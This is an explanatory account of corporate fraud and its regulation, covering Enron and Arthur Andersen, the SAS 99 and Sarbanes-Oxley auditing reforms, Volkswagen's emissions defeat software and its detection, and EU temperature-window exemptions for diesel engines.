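Enron reported pre-tax profits of $1.5 billion for the five quarters to September 2001, excluding the charge for closing the Raptors. Without the Raptors, it would have reported $429 million. Powers and colleagues put the overstatement at almost $1 billion, although their quarterly figures add up to slightly more. In the last quarter of 2000, Enron reported a profit of $286 million but would have reported a loss of $176 million without the Raptors.

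### How much Andersen knew

Andersen knew about the Raptors because its accountants had helped to design them. They also advised on repairing them, and the firm charged about $1.3 million for its Raptor work. Powers and colleagues had no doubt that Andersen was in a position to understand every critical feature. Andersen agreed to the price at which Raptor III acquired its New Power rights, equivalent to $10.75 a share, while Enron was already telling employees that the public would probably pay $18 to $20.

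In *Arthur Anderson LLP v. United States*, the government's lawyers, Clement, Wray and Collery, told the Supreme Court that Andersen's own technical experts had called combining the four Raptors to hide losses a "black and white" violation of accounting rules. The Houston team allowed it anyway. Its memorandum of 28 December 2000 records that it had consulted two partners in Chicago about the 45-day guarantee. Andersen's files also contain a version amended on 12 October 2001, four days before Enron announced its losses. The amended version states that the Chicago partners had advised against the guarantee.

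Carl Bass, one of Andersen's technical experts, had criticised several of Enron's deals. Enron complained, and in early 2001 Andersen stopped him from advising on the company's accounts. According to Clement and colleagues, the explanation was that he was "not sufficiently on board with Enron's accounting attitude".

On 5 February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. An e-mail written the next day, which congressional investigators later released, shows that they talked about Fastow's conflict of interest and Enron's dependence on deals to meet its profit targets. They also noted that the fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year. They decided to keep the client. A week after the e-mail David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, told the audit committee of Enron's board that Andersen had reviewed the company's disclosures about related parties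 and would approve the accounts. According to Powers and colleagues, Andersen did not tell the committee about its partners' doubts.

Andersen earned $25 million a year from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other work. Berardino told the House hearing that only $13 million of the other work was consulting and that the rest was mostly tax and audit-related. He said the fees had not compromised the firm's independence. Clement and colleagues put the 2000 total higher, at about $58 million. Berardino was right that the split between auditing and consulting isn't the whole issue, since any firm would be reluctant to lose a client that pays $25 million for its audit alone. But from 1997 to 2001 Andersen also charged $5.7 million for work on the Chewco and LJM deals, so its auditors were judging accounting that the firm had helped to devise.

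Enron hid information from Andersen, possibly as late as 2001. When Enron bought out Chewco that March, the contract listed one payment of $5.7 million only as "breakage costs". Powers and colleagues found some evidence that staff chose the vague label because the auditors were less likely to notice it. Their committee never properly heard Andersen's side. It says Andersen refused to let it interview the staff who knew about the deals, but Berardino told Congress that the firm was arranging interviews when Enron dismissed it (CNN Money, 2002).

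Enron therefore deceived Andersen about the barges, if the SEC's account of the promise is right, and partly deceived it about Chewco. It did not deceive Andersen about the Raptors, which inflated Enron's profits by more in five quarters than Chewco had in four years, even after allowing for tax. Andersen's accountants had the details of the scheme in front of them and may have wrongly believed that the rules permitted it. That is hard to believe in the case of the December guarantee, because their own experts had told them it broke the rules.

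### The shredding and the end of the firm

In August 2001 Enron's chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, resigned unexpectedly. That month a vice-president, Sherron Watkins, told the chairman that she feared an accounting scandal. Enron's law firm then looked into her warning. In June Andersen had paid a $7 million fine over its audits of another client, Waste Management, and it was under an SEC order not to break securities law again. On 9 October Nancy Temple, a lawyer at Andersen, wrote in her notes that an SEC investigation was "highly probable".

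Andersen's policy was to keep the papers that supported its final opinion and destroy everything else when an audit ended. The Enron team had mostly ignored this policy. On 10 October Michael Odom, a partner in Houston, urged staff to follow it, saying that if they destroyed something in the normal course and somebody sued the next day, "that's great". Two days later Temple e-mailed Odom to suggest he remind the Enron team of the policy, although it also prohibited destroying related material once litigation threatened.

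Andersen received a copy of the SEC's first letter to Enron on 19 October. On 23 October Duncan called an urgent meeting and told the whole team to comply with the policy. Andersen's staff destroyed more than two tons of paper in about four weeks, according to the ABA Journal's *Of Motives and Memos*. They also deleted tens of thousands of e-mails and other files. They stopped on 9 November, the day after the SEC served a subpoena on the firm.

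In March 2002 prosecutors charged Andersen itself with corruptly persuading its staff to destroy evidence. The charge did not concern the quality of the audits. Duncan pleaded guilty to obstruction and testified against the firm. The jury convicted Andersen in June, and the judge later fined it $500,000 and put it on probation for five years. *Significant Meaninglessness*, a legal commentary published by the Cato Institute, argues that the verdict apparently rested only on Temple's advice to Duncan to alter a draft memorandum, rather than on the shredding. In the draft, Duncan had recorded his concern that Enron's announcement of its losses could mislead investors.

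On 31 May 2005, in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction, holding that the trial judge had not properly explained the crime to the jury. The New York Times reported that the instructions did not require jurors to find that Andersen knew it was doing wrong, or to connect the destruction of documents with any particular official proceeding. The court did not declare the firm innocent. Prosecutors could have retried it, but they dropped the case that November, and a judge let Duncan withdraw his guilty plea.

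None of this could revive the firm. Clients had begun to leave before the trial, and the SEC does not accept audits from a firm with a criminal conviction, so Andersen stopped auditing public companies at the end of August 2002. Its worldwide staff had fallen from about 85,000 to around 200 by the time of the Supreme Court's ruling, and those who remained mainly dealt with lawsuits. By then, four large firms audited most of the world's biggest companies.

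## The fraud rules written after Enron, 2002 to 2007

In July 2002, the month after a jury convicted Andersen, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It changed who hires a public company's auditors, what else they may sell the company and who inspects their work. Later that year the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's main body, issued Statement on Auditing Standards 99 (SAS 99), which changed how auditors look for fraud. SAS 99 mainly helps auditors whom a company is trying to deceive, while the Act also deals with auditors who can see what a client is doing but have reasons to let it pass, as Andersen did with the Raptors.

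### What auditors had to do before 2002

An earlier standard, SAS 82, covered all four years of accounts that Enron later withdrew. Before it took effect in December 1997, regulators and investors had often argued successfully that auditors would have found a fraud if they had applied the existing standards properly, according to *Audit Standards and Fraud Discovery*, a law journal article. SAS 82 made the duty more explicit. Its text, in the PCAOB's *Consideration of Fraud in a Financial Statement Audit*, required auditors to assess the risk of fraud in every audit, ask managers about it, and record any warning signs and their response to them. The standard listed more than 40 such signs, according to CFO, a magazine for finance managers.

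Several of the signs fitted Enron closely, including unusual deals with related parties and complex transactions near the end of the year. The Chewco purchase, the barge sale and the Raptors' guarantee of one another all took place in December.

SAS 82 suggested that auditors examine such deals by investigating whether a related party was involved and where the money came from. At Chewco, the first inquiry could have led Andersen to Michael Kopper, an Enron employee, and the second to Barclays and its cash reserves. But the standard offered these steps only as an example. Auditors who found warning signs could decide that the tests they had already planned were enough and record that decision.

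Critics also complained that auditors rarely questioned anyone outside a client's accounting department, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Auditors' Responsibility for Fraud Detection* (2003). The article also blames a "checklist mentality", citing research in which auditors who worked out the risks for themselves did better than those who looked only for the signs on a list. A better checklist would probably not have saved Andersen, because its partners had already recognised the main risks at Enron when they decided to keep the client.

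### How an auditor applies SAS 99

SAS 99 took effect for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2002. The Journal of Accountancy noted that the draft standard left auditors' responsibility for detecting fraud unchanged and added steps to help them meet it.

The work starts with a meeting in which the audit team, including the partner in charge, discusses how the managers could falsify the accounts and hide it. Under the original rules, which the PCAOB has kept on record, the team must set aside any belief that the managers are honest. The Journal of Accountancy recommends a session of about an hour in which junior staff feel safe to speak. It suggests asking how the client's bookkeeper could steal money without getting caught.

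The auditors then questioned managers, the audit committee and the internal auditors. SAS 99 was the first American standard that also required them to question other employees. People who knew about a fraud have often said afterwards that they would have told someone if anyone had asked. Sherron Watkins might have been such a person at Enron, although she raised the alarm only in August 2001, months after Andersen had approved the company's last accounts.

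Auditors must also compare a company's revenue with other facts about the business. If a factory reports selling more than it can make, some of the sales may be fictitious. ZZZZ Best's job in San Diego would have failed this kind of test, because the contract covered far more carpet than the building could hold.

Next the team considers what it has learned in light of three conditions usually present in a fraud: an incentive or pressure to commit it, an opportunity, and an attitude that lets people justify it to themselves. SAS 82 had named only the first two. Enron was under pressure to protect its credit rating, and Fastow had an opportunity because he was on both sides of the LJM deals. His colleagues could tell themselves that the accounting rules allowed those deals. Auditors can rarely observe such an attitude, so they may not dismiss a risk just because one of the three conditions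 seems to be missing.

Auditors should ordinarily presume a risk of fraud in a company's revenue, since false accounts often include sales recorded too early or invented. Auditors who decide otherwise must write down why. To address the risk, they can ask customers to confirm the terms of a contract and that no side agreement exists. If Andersen had asked Merrill Lynch to do this for the barges, the bank would have had to disclose the promise that the SEC alleges or conceal it from the auditor. The presumption has little bearing on hidden debts like Chewco's.

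The team must also allow for managers who override the company's controls. The main test for this is to examine journal entries, the records that move amounts between accounts. The PCAOB's later version of *Consideration of Fraud in a Financial Statement Audit* describes typical signs of a false entry, such as an account that the company seldom uses, a person who doesn't normally make entries, or a round number recorded at the end of the year with little explanation. Auditors must examine some entries even if the controls look sound.

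This test fits WorldCom better than Enron. WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, admitted in June 2002 that it had recorded $3.8 billion of running costs as investments. Enron had contracts to support its entries for the Raptors, so an auditor who compared the two would have found that they agreed.

SAS 99 requires auditors to look into the business reason for large and unusual transactions. Auditors should have asked about the reason for Enron's bet with Talon against its own shares, but Andersen had helped design the Raptors and did not need a new procedure to learn it.

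Finally, the standard requires "an element of unpredictability" in the choice of audit procedures from year to year, as Manganiello (2004) stressed in *One Key Requirement Needs Emphasis*. People who commit fraud often know what auditors normally test, and they hide it elsewhere. An auditor might count stock at a warehouse without warning, open boxes to check that the stack is not hollow, or test the purity of a liquid, which could have exposed Tino De Angelis's fraud. SAS 82 had mentioned surprise visits only as an option. SAS 99 made some unpredictability compulsory but left the amount to the auditor. Auditors still depend on the client for access, and the PCAOB's text treats delaying or denying access to electronic files or computer staff as a possible sign of fraud.

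Many other countries base their rules on International Standard on Auditing 240 (ISA 240). The version in force from mid-2002 already required auditors to consider fraud. A 2004 revision brought it close to SAS 99, adding a similar presumption about revenue and compulsory tests of journal entries. Both standards require some unpredictability in audit procedures, and *Increase your fraud auditing effectiveness by being unpredictable!* (McKee, 2006) describes 17 ways to achieve it.

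Like SAS 82, SAS 99 did not expect auditors to be experts on forgery.

### Who hires, pays and inspects the auditor

The US *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* bans auditors from selling an audit client eight kinds of service, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems. Under this ban, Andersen would have lost only part of its non-audit income from Enron, because the Act still allows tax work if the client's audit committee approves it in advance. The ban also does not affect the audit fee, which was itself a strong reason for Andersen to keep Enron as a client.

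The Act also requires every listed company to have an audit committee of independent directors. The committee hires the auditor, sets the fee and settles disputes between the auditor and the managers. Auditors must report to it directly, describe any alternative accounting treatments they have discussed with managers, and say which one they prefer. This rule addresses Andersen's failure to tell Enron's audit committee about its partners' doubts. The committee must also let employees report concerns anonymously.

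These changes give shareholders better protection against managers who bully or reward an auditor. But the company still pays the auditor, and its directors may want good results almost as much as its managers do. The Act also requires the lead audit partner to be replaced after five years, to stop auditors from growing too close to a client. That would not have helped much at Enron, because under this rule one partner could still have led all four of the audits that the company later said should not be relied on.

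Until then, American accounting firms had largely policed themselves, with the big firms reviewing one another's work. The Act put the new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in charge. The board has five full-time members, only two of whom may be accountants by profession. The SEC appoints them and approves the board's rules and budget. The board sets auditing standards, and it began by adopting the profession's own, including SAS 99. It inspects every year the firms with more than 100 listed clients, and smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose which audits to examine. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

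Congress protected the income of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board from company pressure more carefully than it protected the income of auditors. Listed companies must pay the board a fee in proportion to their market value, so a company that makes up 1% of the total market value pays about 1% of the bill. A company cannot reduce its share by complaining about an inspector or hire a different board. Congress could have funded audits in a similar way, but it left each company to agree a fee with its own auditor.

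The board also has less power over companies than over auditors. It can demand an auditor's working papers and punish a refusal, but it can only ask the client for documents unless the SEC issues a subpoena. An inspector who reviews an audit of forged invoices may therefore see the same forgeries that fooled the auditor. If the board criticises a firm's system of quality control and the firm fixes the problem within 12 months, the board must keep the criticism secret permanently, so investors may never learn which firms had serious weaknesses.

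### Making managers answer for what they tell the auditor

Auditors still get most of their evidence from the client, so the Act tries to make the client's executives more honest. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must sign a certificate with every annual and quarterly report. They state that, as far as they know, the report contains no serious falsehood, and that they have told the auditor about any fraud by managers. This makes it harder for executives to claim later that someone else was responsible for the accounts. But the certificate is still a management representation, and at Enron one of the two people signing it would have been Fastow, who took part in the fraud.

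The Act also forbids a company's officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, to mislead or coerce an auditor. The SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003) put this ban into effect. It covers customers and lenders who send false confirmations or make side agreements at a manager's direction, if they knew or should have known that doing so could make the accounts misleading to investors. It also covers unsuccessful attempts. Offenders face civil or criminal penalties, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *Sarbanes-Oxley Update* (2003), a law firm's note to clients.

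One of the SEC's examples of improper influence on auditors is trying to have a partner removed from an audit for objecting to the company's accounting. Enron's complaints about Carl Bass came close to this, but the SEC accepts that a company may have good reasons to ask for a new partner, so the SEC would have to show why Enron complained. An older rule had forbidden officers to make misleading statements to auditors since 1979, and it had not stopped Enron. The new rule covers more people and more kinds of pressure, but the SEC can use it to punish a deception only after somebody discovers it.

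Congress dealt with Enron's entities more directly. It now requires companies to disclose all significant off-balance-sheet arrangements. In 2003 American accounting standard-setters replaced the 3% rule with a test based mainly on who bears an entity's risks. Enron bore nearly all of Talon's risks, so under this test a token $30 million from LJM2 would not have kept Talon off Enron's accounts.

### Section 404 and the argument over cost

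The most disputed part of the Act was section 404, which concerns internal controls, the routines a company uses to keep its books accurate. Managers must assess these controls every year, and the auditor must report on them. Auditors testing Enron's controls over the Talon contracts would have had to ask who checked the terms and dates that Fastow and Causey had signed. But controls restrain junior staff better than senior managers, who can override them or agree to ignore them.

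Companies objected to the expense. The Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *The New Order Of SOX Compliance* lists their main complaints about the PCAOB's first standard for this work: auditors spent time and money on low-risk areas, aimed for arbitrary percentages of coverage and repeated checks others had already done.

The PCAOB (2007) proposed a replacement that would focus on the most important matters and drop procedures it considered unnecessary. The SEC (2007) unanimously approved it that July to cut costs, especially for smaller companies. Auditors no longer had to evaluate how managers assessed their own controls. The SEC explained in its approval order that auditors could choose which sites to test based on risk, use what they had learned in earlier audits and rely more on other people's work.

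The companies had a point, because long hours do not guarantee a good audit, as McKesson's auditors had found. But those auditors had also admired a part of the business that was fictitious, and an audit that concentrates on risk works only if the auditor recognises where the risk is. Using earlier audits and other people's work saves money, but if the company is dishonest, the earlier audits may have missed the fraud and the other people may include the company's own staff.

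## Volkswagen's test-detecting software, 2006 to 2015

In 2006, engineers at Volkswagen in Germany were trying to get a diesel engine to pass US emissions tests. The United States was tightening its limit on nitrogen oxides, and new cars had to comply in full from the 2007 model year. Volkswagen wanted to sell many more diesels there. It called the project US'07 and built it around a new two-litre engine, the EA 189.

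The best public account of what happened next is the statement of facts in Volkswagen's 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice. It is better evidence than an accusation because the company accepted every fact in it and promised not to contradict it in public. But lawyers negotiated the text, which covers only the American cars and identifies managers by letters instead of names. It uses "supervisor" for people below the company's top board, so it does not establish what the board knew. Volkswagen has never published the findings of the law firm it hired to investigate.

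### Cleaner exhaust or a more attractive car

The American limit was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, about a quarter of the limit Europe introduced in 2009. It was hard for a diesel to meet because the usual ways to cut nitrogen oxides all have drawbacks for the driver. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017), a study of the software by German and American computer scientists, describes the main methods and their drawbacks.

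Feeding some of the exhaust back into the engine lowers nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which clogs the soot filter. The engine has to burn the filter clean about every 500 kilometres, at temperatures it may never reach on short trips. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, although the company had to make it last 120,000.

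Carmakers can also fit a catalyst that traps nitrogen oxides. It fills up within five minutes, and the engine must then burn extra fuel for up to ten seconds to clear it, which produces more soot.

Larger engines usually inject a urea fluid, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. This works better, but the car has to carry the fluid. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary developing a three-litre diesel, did not want a bigger tank because it would have taken up boot space. It also wanted drivers to go longer between services. Meeting both aims meant using less fluid on the road, which increased pollution.

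Meeting the limit was possible, but according to the statement of facts, Volkswagen's managers concluded that they could not do it with a car that enough Americans would buy.

### How the engineers came to the software

Volkswagen's engineers borrowed the idea from Audi, which already had software with one mode for tests and another for the road. They called it the "acoustic function". On 17 May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by e-mail that the function was "pure" cycle-beating, meaning it served only to get a car through an official test cycle. He wrote that they could "absolutely not" use it in that form for the American project.

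Other engineers objected that autumn, with their superiors' support, and raised the matter with the manager in charge of engine development. At a meeting in November, he decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. His successor chaired another heated meeting in October 2007 and also let the project continue, although he knew that the cars could not pass American tests without the software.

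The deception was deliberate from the start, and several people who disliked it knew how it worked. An auditor working under SAS 99 would have had to question some ordinary employees. Vehicle regulators had no such routine and dealt with the people Volkswagen sent. The US Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment*, which charged six managers, describes a March 2007 meeting at which the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's emissions regulator, had asked to hear about every device that altered the engine's emission controls. Prosecutors say the Volkswagen team described the other devices but did not mention the test-detecting software.

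### How the software recognised a test

The software ran on the engine control unit, a small computer made by the German supplier Bosch. Bosch wrote the code, and Volkswagen filled in the numerical settings for each model. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch created the test-detecting function and Volkswagen switched it on. They worked from Bosch's technical documents, which car enthusiasts trade online, and checked the key parts against the code in real cars.

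When the driver started the engine, the control unit measured the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. The permitted ranges were so wide (−50 to 140 °C for the temperatures) that the car almost always started in test mode. It stayed there until something about the journey ruled out a test. This default helped prevent a car from leaving test mode in the laboratory, which would have exposed Volkswagen. Staying in test mode on the road was a less serious mistake because it only wore out the car's parts a little faster.

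The main check compared how far the car had gone with how long it had been driving. Timing started once the car passed a set speed, which was 9.5 kilometres an hour in one version. For each official test cycle, the control unit stored an upper and a lower curve for the distance a car following the cycle could have covered at any moment.

If a car following one cycle would cover 3 kilometres in the first five minutes, the curves might allow anything from 2.8 to 3.2. A driver held up in traffic might have covered only 2 kilometres by then, and a driver on a motorway 7. Either distance would rule out that cycle until the car was next started. Once the car was outside the curves for every stored cycle, the control unit switched to road mode. Real journeys rarely match an official cycle for long, so this usually happened soon after the driver set off.

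The earliest versions, from 2005 and 2006, had no such curves and relied on cruder signs such as the number of engine revolutions. Bosch's documents show five pairs of curves from May 2007 and seven by 2009, and some later cars had ten.

The check produced a single signal, 1 for a test and 0 for the road, which other parts of the engine software used to choose their settings. The signal could change how much fuel the engine injected and how much exhaust it recirculated. In 2005 it affected one or two parts of the software, and by 2009 about ten. On the road, the two-litre cars sometimes emitted 35 times the legal limit. Audi's three-litre cars used a separate device that injected less urea outside tests.

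### What the firmware study found

Contag and colleagues also wrote a program, CurveDiff, to look for this kind of detection in firmware, the software stored in a control unit. It searches for pairs of curves that the code uses as upper and lower limits on the same journey and tests whether a known official test cycle fits between them. They ran it on 963 copies of Volkswagen group firmware, and it finished analyzing 924 of them, taking less than two minutes each on average.

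The analysis tool CurveDiff found the test-detection code in 406 engine firmware images, or 44% of those it examined. In 73 of the 406, Volkswagen had disabled every pair of curves by giving it impossible values, which left 333 with at least one working pair. In at least 247, the detection signal changed the settings for exhaust recirculation.

The copies came from enthusiasts' collections and Volkswagen's website for repair shops, and many belonged to the same few models, so the 44% can't be used to estimate the share of the company's cars that cheated. Code also can't show how much a car pollutes. But it is hard to think of an innocent reason for engine software to store the time and distance of official tests. Some copies dated as late as October 2016, a year after Volkswagen confessed, still contained working curves, although Contag and colleagues warn that other conditions may have affected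 whether the device operated.

CurveDiff would have missed a simpler trick that the team found by hand in the Fiat 500X. For the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after a start, the car could clean its nitrogen oxide trap on a schedule that Bosch's documents label "homologation", another word for type approval. After that, it cleaned the trap less often. The European test lasted only 20 minutes, so it ended before the change. Fiat Chrysler had said in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. That may be literally true, because a timer runs the same way whether or not the car is being tested.

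Regulators therefore could not have relied on a program like CurveDiff to catch every cheat. Contag and colleagues also built it after Volkswagen had confessed, when they knew what to look for.

### Three cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted to show that diesels sold under America's strict emissions limits were clean on the road, so that Europe could demand the same. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 in California in 2013.

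The engineers put portable instruments in the back of each car to sample its exhaust as they drove. They used five routes that included a motorway, hilly country roads and city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They also drove the Passat to Seattle and back. CARB let them use its laboratory, where both Volkswagens met the limit on the standard test.

On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The highest reading was about 40 times the limit according to Volkswagen's statement of facts, but 35 times according to the indictment. The BMW generally stayed at or below the limit, except on the hilly route.

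The engineers tested only three cars, two Volkswagens and a BMW, and cars often pollute somewhat more on the road than in a laboratory. But comparing the results made other explanations less likely. A broken part should have raised the Volkswagens' emissions in the laboratory too, and faulty instruments or unusually hard routes should have affected the BMW. The engineers could not tell from the results why the Volkswagens behaved so differently, and their May 2014 report did not accuse the company of cheating.

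### Sixteen months of explanations

Some Volkswagen employees had heard the results in March 2014. According to the indictment, a message that circulated in the company in April said that some people at a presentation of the study suspected that the cars detected when they were on test rollers. Oliver Schmidt, who ran Volkswagen's American emissions office, passed the message on and added that he wanted to keep the study within his office for now.

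Engineers in Germany formed a task force to answer the regulators. On 28 April it showed a manager the fines Volkswagen might have to pay for each car if the regulators discovered the device. According to the statement of facts, managers then chose to hide the device while appearing to cooperate.

CARB, working with the EPA, asked increasingly detailed questions. On 1 October 2014 Volkswagen's team blamed various technical faults and the way people had driven the cars. In December the company recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update that it said would fix the problem.

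The update also made the software better at recognising a test. In 2012 parts had begun to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode too long on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They explained this to two managers, using a document that showed how the software worked, and each manager told them to destroy the document.

To solve this, the engineers had the software start the car in road mode and switch to test mode only when it detected a test. They made detection more reliable by also checking the angle of the steering wheel, since drivers don't turn the wheel when a car is tested on rollers. A manager approved this in April 2013. Volkswagen installed the function in new cars and later added it to older ones during maintenance, telling regulators and customers that the update improved the cars.

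Contag and colleagues found a version of the steering check in firmware for the Passat from December 2014. If the wheel stayed more than 20 degrees from straight ahead for over a second, the control unit ruled out a test. This check allowed Volkswagen to use much looser curves, and one pair fitted ten official test cycles.

In May 2015 CARB began testing cars that had received the update and found that their emissions had improved only slightly. Its technicians then changed the laboratory test, driving one part of the standard cycle repeatedly on the rollers. Because Volkswagen's engineers had designed the software around the cycle's fixed pattern of driving, the car injected too little urea during the changed test, and its nitrogen oxide emissions rose as the test went on.

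CARB and the EPA still could not prove what the software did, but none of Volkswagen's explanations fitted the results. The agencies said they would not certify the company's 2016 two-litre diesels without a better explanation. Volkswagen could otherwise have offered new excuses for years while it went on selling cars, but now each week of delay kept its new models out of American showrooms.

Managers in Germany asked for a briefing and received it on 27 July. On 5 August Schmidt and a colleague met a CARB official in Michigan and, according to the indictment, blamed "irregularities" and "abnormalities". On 17 August Schmidt wrote that one employee should not attend an upcoming meeting in California "so he would not have to consciously lie". The next day managers approved a script for the meeting that would continue the concealment.

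At the meeting on 19 August, an employee ignored the script and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently on test rollers than on the road. On 3 September a manager formally admitted that the cars had a defeat device, but gave the impression that he had only just learned of it. The EPA publicly accused Volkswagen on 18 September, and the company's chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned five days later.

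In the days before the formal admission, a company lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and that they should check what they had. Several understood this as advice to delete documents. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of them, and some asked an outside engineering firm to do the same. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files.

The regulators did less well with Audi's three-litre cars. In January 2015 CARB said that it would not approve the 2016 models until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi's staff falsely confirmed this on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. CARB already knew that the group's two-litre cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, and that nobody had explained why. It could have tested a three-litre car on the road with portable instruments instead of relying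 on Audi's word. The EPA exposed the three-litre cars in November 2015. Volkswagen denied the charge that day, and Audi conceded part of it 17 days later.

### Why official testing missed it

The American test was as predictable as the European one, and the few checks on cars already in use normally used the same test. American regulators also relied on what manufacturers told them. Each application had to describe and justify every device that could weaken the emission controls, and Volkswagen left this one out. Volkswagen also signed a statement that, to the best of its "information and belief", its emission controls would not cause pollution beyond what the law allowed. Like the representations that auditors collect from a client's managers, this statement gave prosecutors grounds for a false-statement charge later, but it did not help regulators find the device, which was hidden in code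 they did not normally read.

Regulators had some reason to suspect engine software. In the early 1990s General Motors sold Cadillacs that polluted more with the air conditioning on, which the official test required to be off. The company paid $11 million and recalled the cars. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines settled claims that their software saved fuel on the motorway by emitting more nitrogen oxides. The EPA then began to use portable instruments on trucks, but rarely on cars. This was a defensible use of a small budget when diesels were only about 1% of American car sales, but it left a gap in testing that Volkswagen's plan depended on.

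Arthur Andersen had the details of Enron's Raptors in its own files, but nothing suggests that CARB or the EPA knew about Volkswagen's device before August 2015, or had any financial reason to overlook it. Their main failure before 2014 was to keep using a test that a carmaker could prepare for. Their approval of the three-litre Audis is harder to excuse, because by then they had a specific warning and a way to check.

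### Penalties and trials

In March 2017, the company pleaded guilty to conspiracy to defraud the United States and Volkswagen's customers, obstruction of justice, and importing cars by means of false statements. It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. It also accepted three years of oversight by an outside monitor, whom the government chose from candidates the company proposed.

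Compensation for owners cost more than the fines. The US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* with the engineering firm IAV puts Volkswagen's payments to American car owners and to a fund for reducing nitrogen oxide pollution at about $11 billion. That is nearly $19,000 for each of the about 585,000 American cars in the scheme. IAV, which was half owned by Volkswagen and had helped to design and test the software, agreed to a $35 million fine. Prosecutors accepted that it had played a minor role and could not afford more.

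German prosecutors fined Volkswagen 1 billion euros and Audi 800 million in 2018. Bosch paid 90 million euros in 2019 for failing to supervise its part of the work properly.

American courts imprisoned two of the people involved, both of whom had pleaded guilty. James Liang, an engineer who had worked on the device from 2006, received 40 months in August 2017, and Schmidt received seven years that December. The other five managers in the indictment were believed to be in Germany, which does not normally send its citizens to the United States for trial.

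German courts have moved slowly. In June 2023 a Munich court gave Rupert Stadler, Audi's former chief executive, a suspended sentence after he confessed to letting sales continue when he should have known the cars might be illegal. In May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a Braunschweig court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and employees of fraud. It sentenced two to prison, one for four and a half years, and gave the others suspended sentences. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre* reported in November 2026 that an appeal was still pending, so the verdict was not final.

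Winterkorn denies wrongdoing. American prosecutors charged him in 2018 with conspiracy and fraud, alleging that he learned of the cheating in 2014 and agreed to continue it. Volkswagen has said that a memo about the West Virginia study was in his weekend post in May 2014, but that it has no record of whether he read it. His trial in Braunschweig began in September 2024 and stopped within weeks, after he had an accident. The court later put the case on hold because of his health.

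On 24 November 2026 the same court opened its fifth and last large trial over the affair. According to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, prosecutors accuse six former managers and employees of knowing about the device and failing to stop the production and sale of more than nine million cars. The court has scheduled hearings until December 2028.

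## Engine-protection exemptions and temperature windows, 2015 to 2026

Many diesels from other makers also polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, although most had no software for recognising a test. Their makers programmed them to clean the exhaust less in cold weather, and said that this protected the engine. Lawyers use the term "temperature window" for the range of outside temperatures within which a car cleans its exhaust fully. Regulators knowingly approved some of these windows, and courts still disagree about whether they were legal.

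### Why carmakers recirculate less exhaust in the cold

Nitrogen oxides form when nitrogen and oxygen from the air react in the heat and pressure of the engine. Exhaust gas recirculation reduces the heat by letting some of the exhaust back through a valve into the air entering the cylinders. Exhaust contains little oxygen, so the fuel burns at a lower temperature. The car's control unit adjusts the valve from moment to moment. At a recirculation rate of 30%, exhaust makes up 30% of the gas entering the cylinders.

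The engine then uses more fuel, and some of the extra soot settles in the valve, the cooler and the pipes between them. *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others* (Cockerill, 2026), an English judgment on claims against several carmakers, describes how unburnt fuel and acids condense into a sticky layer that traps soot. The valve can then jam, and the engine may jerk, stall or lose power. In some systems water also condenses and freezes. Gas condenses more readily on cold surfaces, so carmakers want to recirculate less of it in winter. Cockerill took this description from the carmakers' text and, at that point in the judgment, accepted only that engineers knew of the risks, not that they were severe.

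A temperature window reduces exhaust recirculation outside set limits. The dealer who sold one Volkswagen Caddy told a court that the car recirculated exhaust at the full rate down to an outside temperature of 10 °C, then steadily less until it stopped at −5 °C. At 2.5 °C, halfway between the two, it would have recirculated half the normal amount.

### A ban with an exception

EU Regulation 715/2007 governed the emissions of these cars. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *GSMB Invest* (2022) reproduces the relevant articles. The regulation's definition of a defeat device includes parts that respond to temperature, if they weaken the emission controls in "normal vehicle operation and use". Article 5(2) bans such devices, with three exceptions. Two cover starting the engine and conditions that the official tests already largely include. The third covers a device needed to protect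 the engine against damage or accident "and for safe operation of the vehicle".

The regulation does not specify how serious or how likely the damage must be. The maker first judged whether its own device qualified, and often nobody reviewed that judgment. Another EU regulation required makers to tell the approval authority how exhaust gas recirculation worked at low temperatures and how this affected emissions. But the same article exempted diesels from the laboratory test at −7 °C that petrol cars had to pass, so the authority had no measurements to compare with the maker's description. The standard test took place at 20 to 30 °C, temperatures at which a car with a typical window ran recirculation in full.

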